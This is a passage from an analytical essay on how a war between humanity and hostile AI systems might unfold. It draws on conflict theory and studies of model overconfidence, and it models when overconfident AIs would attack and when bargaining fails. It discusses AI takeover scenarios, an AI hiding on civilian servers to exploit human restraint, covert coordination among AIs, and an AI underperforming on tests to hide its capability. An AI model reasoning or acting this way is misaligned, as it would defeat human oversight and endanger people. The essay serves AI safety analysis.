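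Nuclear deterrence seems less likely to carry over to a conflict with AI. Weisiger argues that no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that got through could do intolerable damage. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities they want to keep. An AI whose copies ran on servers in dozens of countries might have no city it cared about, and people would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons on their own data centres when they could cut the power. Deterrence would become more relevant if an AI took control of a state or built an openly defended headquarters, as in Karnofsky's scenarios.

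### Winning a war and ruling afterwards

Finally, Weisiger argues that victory on the battlefield doesn't give the winner control. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted.

Afghanistan also shows that who counts as the winner of a war can depend on when it is judged. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) counts the American war there as a victory that took a few months, and uses his theory to explain why the Soviet Union had lost there after a decade. In 2021 the Taliban retook the country. Statistics that record who won the fighting may therefore make lasting control look easier than it is.

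An AI might be better than an army at watching people, which is one part of ruling. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. To watch the whole world at that ratio, an AI would need about 46 million copies, which would work around the clock without pay. At the 100 watts per copy implied by Karnofsky's assumptions, they would use less than five gigawatts, a small fraction of the power that US data centres use today.

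But the East German government fell that same year despite all this surveillance. Knowing a great deal about its opponents didn't help once crowds filled the streets and officials were unwilling to order soldiers to shoot. An AI would need people or robots to act on what it learned. If it relied on people, they might also be unwilling to act.

Weisiger also doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If people suspected that calls for surrender came from an AI, they might resist more strongly. The evidence on this is mixed. Studies haven't found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, but those messages were about ordinary political questions in countries that weren't under occupation.

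Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to attack once defenders use advanced AI. This would protect countries that had trustworthy AI of their own. It would also protect a hostile AI that had fortified and supplied a site, which could make resistance harder. People would therefore have a strong reason to act before the AI could do this.

### Neither side could go home

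Past unequal wars are a seriously limited guide to a conflict with AI, because weaker sides have often won by lasting until the stronger side gave up and left. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that this happened because the weaker side was fighting for survival and the stronger side wasn't, so a frustrated public or rival politicians eventually forced the stronger side's leaders to stop. The United States, for example, remained a superpower after losing in Vietnam.

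Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's theory explains too little, partly because strong countries often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. But his own theory also depends on wars lasting long enough for the stronger side's public to turn against them. If people and an AI were fighting over who would control the world, neither would have anywhere to withdraw to. Weaker sides won 63% of wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies, but that figure would then be a poor guide to either side's chances.

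Guerrilla warfare also depends on the enemy's restraint. Guerrillas can't stay home to defend their families and farms, which leaves both within the enemy's reach. In 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa decided to keep fighting partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. But the British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Arreguín-Toft finds that guerrilla defence can bring unbearable losses when an invader shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population. People resisting an AI that was indifferent to their deaths couldn't count on guerrilla warfare, the method that has served weaker sides best, unless the AI needed them alive to work for it.

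If the AI were the weaker side, it would hide on computers that people also use. Governments would readily delete the AI, but would hesitate to switch off a hospital's servers to do so. That restraint would help the AI as an occupying army's restraint helps guerrillas.

Mack's argument might still apply early in a conflict, when people would be much stronger than the AI. An AI that occupied a few data centres and attacked nobody might not look like a threat to anyone's survival. Governments could get tired of an expensive search, especially if the AI offered useful services in return for being left alone. If they gave up, they would be doing what strong countries have done in many small wars. But those countries' opponents stayed small after the troops left, while an AI might grow.

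## Misjudged strength and the timing of an attack

A hostile AI that was still growing would have to decide when to stop hiding and attack. It would probably lose if it attacked too early, but if it waited too long, people might find it or another system might replace it. To choose the right moment, it would need to estimate its chances of winning accurately. An AI with uneven abilities could be superb at hacking and still be bad at making that estimate.

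The ability to judge whether a takeover would succeed would also be hard to train. An AI can attack a practice network thousands of times and count how often it gets in, but it can't practise taking over the world. It would have to combine guesses about its own skills, people's reactions and untested technology, and it could only find out whether it was right by attacking.

### How well AI systems judge their own chances

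In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models how likely they were to complete coding tasks, and every model overestimated its chances. They then offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model earned $1 if it completed the task and lost $1 if it failed, and each model could do about half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 stayed almost as overconfident after repeated failures and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made money, mainly because it became more cautious. The models' decisions were close to rational given what they believed about their chances. An AI like this might plan an attack sensibly but still attack too early because it overestimated its chance of winning.

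Those models are old, but newer ones are also overconfident before, during and after a task. Before starting, the models in *Blind Spots* (2026) overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. Agents halfway through long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026) were 77% confident on average, but only 31% succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents using Google's Gemini estimated their success rate at 77% after finishing their work, but the true rate was 22%.

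It is unclear whether this problem will disappear as AI improves. The weakest models in *Blind Spots* were the most overconfident, but Barkan and colleagues found no consistent improvement in newer and larger models.

### The most overconfident AI attacks first

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, works out what such errors would mean if there were many hostile AIs. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the enemy while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed.

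Suppose a thousand AIs are secretly preparing to attack. Each one estimates how many years of preparation would give it an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true answer, 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Most of the AIs are roughly right, but the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never came close to year 10.

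The average time of the first attack is the expected minimum of the sample. For n independent estimates with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

μ − σeₙ

where eₙ is how many standard deviations the lowest of n draws from a bell curve falls below the mean, on average. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of ten draws are 3.078 standard deviations apart on average. The curve is symmetrical, so e₁₀ is half of that, or 1.54. For a thousand draws, it is about 3.24. The expected first attack is therefore at

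10 − 2 × 3.24 = 3.5 years with a thousand AIs

10 − 2 × 1.54 = 6.9 years with ten AIs

These averages are slightly lower than the most common results in titotal's simulations, which were 3.8 and 7.5 years, partly because a few very early attacks pull them down.

### What happens if the AIs make the same mistakes

This calculation assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes, but copies of one model would probably share many of them. If any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, we can treat each AI's error as a shared part plus a private part. Only the private part makes one AI more optimistic than the rest, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the expected first attack among a thousand AIs is at

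10 − 2 × √0.1 × 3.24 = 7.95 years

or about year 8. Four independent AIs would produce a first attack at about the same time. The table also shows how likely it is that no AI attacks before year 10.

| Hostile AIs | First attack, independent estimates | Chance that none is early | First attack, correlation of 0.9 | Chance that none is early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Year 8.3 | 13% | Year 9.5 | 39% |
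| 10 | Year 6.9 | 0.1% | Year 9.0 | 31% |
| 1,000 | Year 3.5 | Practically zero | Year 7.9 | 14% |

Correlation between the AIs' estimates also leaves people less time to respond. When a thousand AIs make independent estimates, the first attack comes about six and a half years before the average AI plans to strike. With a correlation of 0.9, it comes only about two years before.

There is some indirect evidence that even different models would make similar mistakes about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in to pressure from a user. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The answers seemed to describe AI assistants in general. If models judged their chances in a war the same way, a thousand AIs from several companies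 might produce only a few distinct estimates.

The shared part of the error might also be biased. If every AI were three years too optimistic, which is plausible given the tests of overconfidence, the first attack in the correlated case would come at about year 5.

AIs that could talk to one another might correct their individual errors by pooling their estimates. The average of a thousand independent estimates would be within a few weeks of the right answer, so a group that agreed to act on the average would attack at almost exactly the right time. But the members would have to find one another without people noticing, and all of them would have to keep to the agreement. titotal doubts that such a group would hold together, since even its rational members couldn't be sure that the others were rational. Pooling estimates also wouldn't correct an error that all the AIs shared.

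### Rapid progress and cautious AIs

titotal also considers AIs that appear at different times. In one version of the model, developers release new systems over five years. The preparation a system needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 3 years to 1. In half of 10,000 simulations, the first attack came within 1.7 years, typically from an early system that was 7.6 years too optimistic. The best systems arrived too late to strike first.

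Different assumptions can reverse this result. When titotal spread the releases over 50 years, with much smaller errors and the necessary preparation falling from 100 years to 1, a late and accurate system attacked first. The early systems were too optimistic, but they still thought they needed many decades, so better systems had time to overtake them. When the earliest systems needed only 70 years of preparation, one of them attacked first and failed. The outcome depends on whether AI improves enough to win before the first overconfident system attacks.

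Very rapid progress could therefore defeat the argument. titotal accepts that an intelligence explosion might take an AI from harmless to unbeatable before any weaker one attacked, but thinks this extremely unlikely. Now that AI is speeding up AI research, it looks less far-fetched than it did in early 2024. But titotal's other reply is still good. If an AI has to reach some level of ability before the explosion begins, systems below that level could attack first and alert people.

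A cautious AI might allow for its own errors by waiting until it was almost certain to win. In the original model, each AI would have to add about six and a half years to its estimate for the first attack to come on time. Even if most did this, an AI that added no margin would probably attack before the others. titotal gives the extreme example of an AI that would accept a one-in-a-million chance of success because it valued the prize so highly. Many of the models Barkan and colleagues tested were risk-averse, which suggests that real systems may be more careful than that.

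### Attacking at poor odds because of a rival

An AI could also attack too early without misjudging anything. Sotala points out that if several AIs are preparing to take over, each one risks another striking first. Attacking may then be rational even if the AI will probably lose, because waiting would lower its chances further.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning if it attacks now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but each year there is a 50% chance that a rival attacks first or that people delete the AI. It would have a 25% chance of lasting two years, so waiting would give it a 15% chance of winning overall, and it would do better to attack now. Waiting would be better only if the yearly risk were below about 42%.

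A developer who replaces its models every few months puts them under similar pressure to act soon, even without a rival. This pressure may be greatest for the weakest models, since they are the least likely to ever become strong enough. But an AI that expected its successor to share its goals would have much less reason to hurry. Copies of one model might therefore wait, while models from competing companies raced one another.

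Sotala suggests that the attacker might want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs, rather than to take over the world. In a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems turn on people despite knowing that they will probably fail.

### Whether a failed attack would help people

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a failed or limited attack that alerts people to the danger. Some past disasters have provoked strong reactions, and titotal expects warning shots to do the same. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to decades of stricter airport security. The Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll.

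COVID-19 is the main counterexample to the idea that more deaths lead to a stronger reaction. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, it caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, adds that scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Even the possibility might have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but such research continued largely unrestricted.

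Two cyberattacks suggest that people react more to disruption they can see. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, affected only its billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. An AI attack that mostly damaged data might get less attention than it deserved.

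People also have to understand what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI companies couldn't do the same, because they don't know in detail how their systems work. They can retrain a system until it misbehaves less often without learning why it misbehaved.

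Even a strong reaction might have the wrong target. The United States responded to the September 2001 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. After an AI attack, companies might argue that people need better AI to defend themselves, and governments might agree. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers this the most likely response to a cyberattack that used AI. But the new AI might have the same fault as the one that attacked.

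An attack by an AI with uneven abilities could also falsely reassure people. The AI that is worst at judging its chances may attack first, and if it is also bad at fighting, its attack might look ridiculous. People could then conclude that AI isn't dangerous when they had seen only the least competent attacker. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were few hostile AIs, since people would eventually notice a series of increasingly serious attacks. That assumes the attacks would be far enough apart, but they might come close together if the AIs shared most of their errors.

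Other hostile AIs would also learn from a failed attack which methods people had noticed and how quickly governments had responded. Some might attack at once, before people tightened security. Sotala warns that a very damaging attack, even if it failed, could also weaken the institutions that would have to prevent the next one.

These historical cases don't show how often alarms work, because people picked them to support an argument. But they suggest that a failed attack would help most if its cause were obvious and somebody had a plan ready. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that uneven capabilities make warning shots more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and that almost nobody is working on how to use one.

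### Why a deal normally beats fighting

An AI and humanity might also reach an agreement instead of fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is puzzling because it harms both sides. If they could agree in advance on the likely result, they could divide what was in dispute accordingly and avoid the destruction.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this idea to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. The model isn't meant for a vastly stronger AI, which could win at so little cost that it had no reason to bargain. It works as follows:

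1. The two sides are competing for resources worth 1 in total.
2. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the resources.
3. The winner takes whatever is left.

By fighting, the AI can expect p(1 − d) and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war if the AI's share is between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting. Both sides would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. The range of acceptable deals is always as wide as the share of resources war would destroy, whatever each side's chance of winning. A weak side gets a worse deal, but there is always a deal it should prefer to war.

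### How disagreement over the odds prevents a deal

This changes if the two sides disagree about who would win. The table shows the smallest share each side would accept, with destruction still at 20%.

| AI's estimate of its chance | Humans' estimate of the AI's chance | AI's minimum | Humans' minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 48% | 96% |
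| 70% | 30% | 56% | 56% | 112% |

In the last row, the two sides demand more than there is to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. In general, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate of them by no more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. When war destroys 20%, the limit is 25 percentage points. Halfway through their tasks, the agents in *Last Step Matters* overestimated their chances of success by 46 points. If an AI overestimated its chances in a war by that much and humans judged them correctly, a deal would be possible only if war destroyed at least about 32% of what the two sides were dividing.

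Misjudged strength is more likely to cause a war when there are many AIs and any of them could start one alone. Suppose a thousand AIs independently estimate their chances of winning, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The most optimistic would put its chances at about 82%. If people put its chances at 50%, it would reject every deal they were willing to offer, even though most of the other AIs would accept one.

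Uneven abilities make the odds especially hard to agree on. The AI from the earlier examples scores 9 in hacking, 9 in persuasion and 1 in repair, while humans score 4 in each. Both sides could know all six scores and still disagree about the odds. If the AI thinks the best ability decides the war, it will put its chances at 69%, while people who think the worst ability decides it will put the AI's chances at 20%. The AI will then demand at least 55% of the resources and people will demand at least 64%. An AI that scored 6 in everything would have a 60% chance under either rule, so this disagreement wouldn't arise.

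Goldstein also expects the AI's "unusual spread of strengths and weaknesses" to make the odds hard to judge, especially with no past war between people and AI to learn from. Some leaders may not consider bargaining at all because they find it absurd that a machine could resist them.

### Why the two sides might hide their strength

Fearon argues that each side has a reason to mislead the other about its strength, because a side that seems stronger can demand more. Each will therefore doubt what the other says, even when it is true. This makes it harder for them to reduce their disagreement by sharing what they know, as two honest sides could.

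Some strengths also disappear once a side proves it has them. An AI could prove it can break into a power grid by doing so, but engineers would then look for the flaw and fix it. People who had found a blind spot in the AI would have the same problem.

An AI might also pretend to be weak. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a case where people would stop a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. In that case, the AI will hide its ability if it expects to lose less by hiding it than it would gain by continuing to operate, whether or not it is hostile. People would then learn very little from testing the systems that worried them most. However, hiding ability well also takes self-knowledge. An AI that wants to score exactly 50% on a test must know which questions it can answer, and an overconfident one will score lower than it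 intended. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for people to notice.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such failures come from the two sides' incentives, not from a lack of ability. More intelligent negotiators might therefore do no better.

### How shifting power prevents a deal

Even two sides that agreed on the odds might fight if they expected the odds to change. Goldstein describes two rounds of bargaining, where a war in the first round settles both. Suppose each round is over resources worth 1, and war still destroys 20% of them. The uneven AI starts with a 20% chance of winning because its poor repair skills would decide a war. By the second round, it will have raised its repair score to 9, which gives it a 69% chance.

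If people fight in the first round, they can expect 80% of what survives from both rounds, or 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If they wait, the most they can get in the first round is everything, or 1. In the second round, an AI that bargained hard would leave them only what they could expect from fighting, 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.25. Waiting therefore gives them at most about 1.25, so they do better to attack straight away.

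Both sides would be better off if the AI promised people 30% in the second round and kept its promise. People could get up to 1.30 in total, and the AI would get at least 0.70 instead of the 0.32 it can expect from a war in the first round. But once the AI was stronger, nothing would stop it from demanding 75%. People would know this in advance, so they wouldn't believe the promise.

Goldstein considers sudden jumps in power more dangerous than gradual growth, because when growth is gradual, rational opponents may be able to adjust a deal in small steps. An AI with uneven capabilities could make such a jump by fixing one weakness that had held back all its plans.

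Some agreements would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and being allowed to improve itself even a little would strengthen it. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and measuring them better, which would address both causes of war. Limits on growth would be hard to enforce against an AI that was already hidden.

A deal could also leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. Mohseni notes that bargaining guarantees each side only what it could get if the talks failed, and a powerful AI could make that very little for humans. An AI could coerce humanity into giving up most of the world's resources just by threatening war.

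Mohseni finds that an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them no larger a share of resources than the share of its output that depends on their cooperation, unless they can inflict losses on it in a conflict. Suppose people need 30% of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that would lose 40% of its output without them could have a reason to leave them that much. If better robots cut the loss to 20%, it would no longer have a reason to leave them 30%. An AI's weaknesses therefore give it a reason to keep a deal, so Mohseni recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still stop them from becoming independent.
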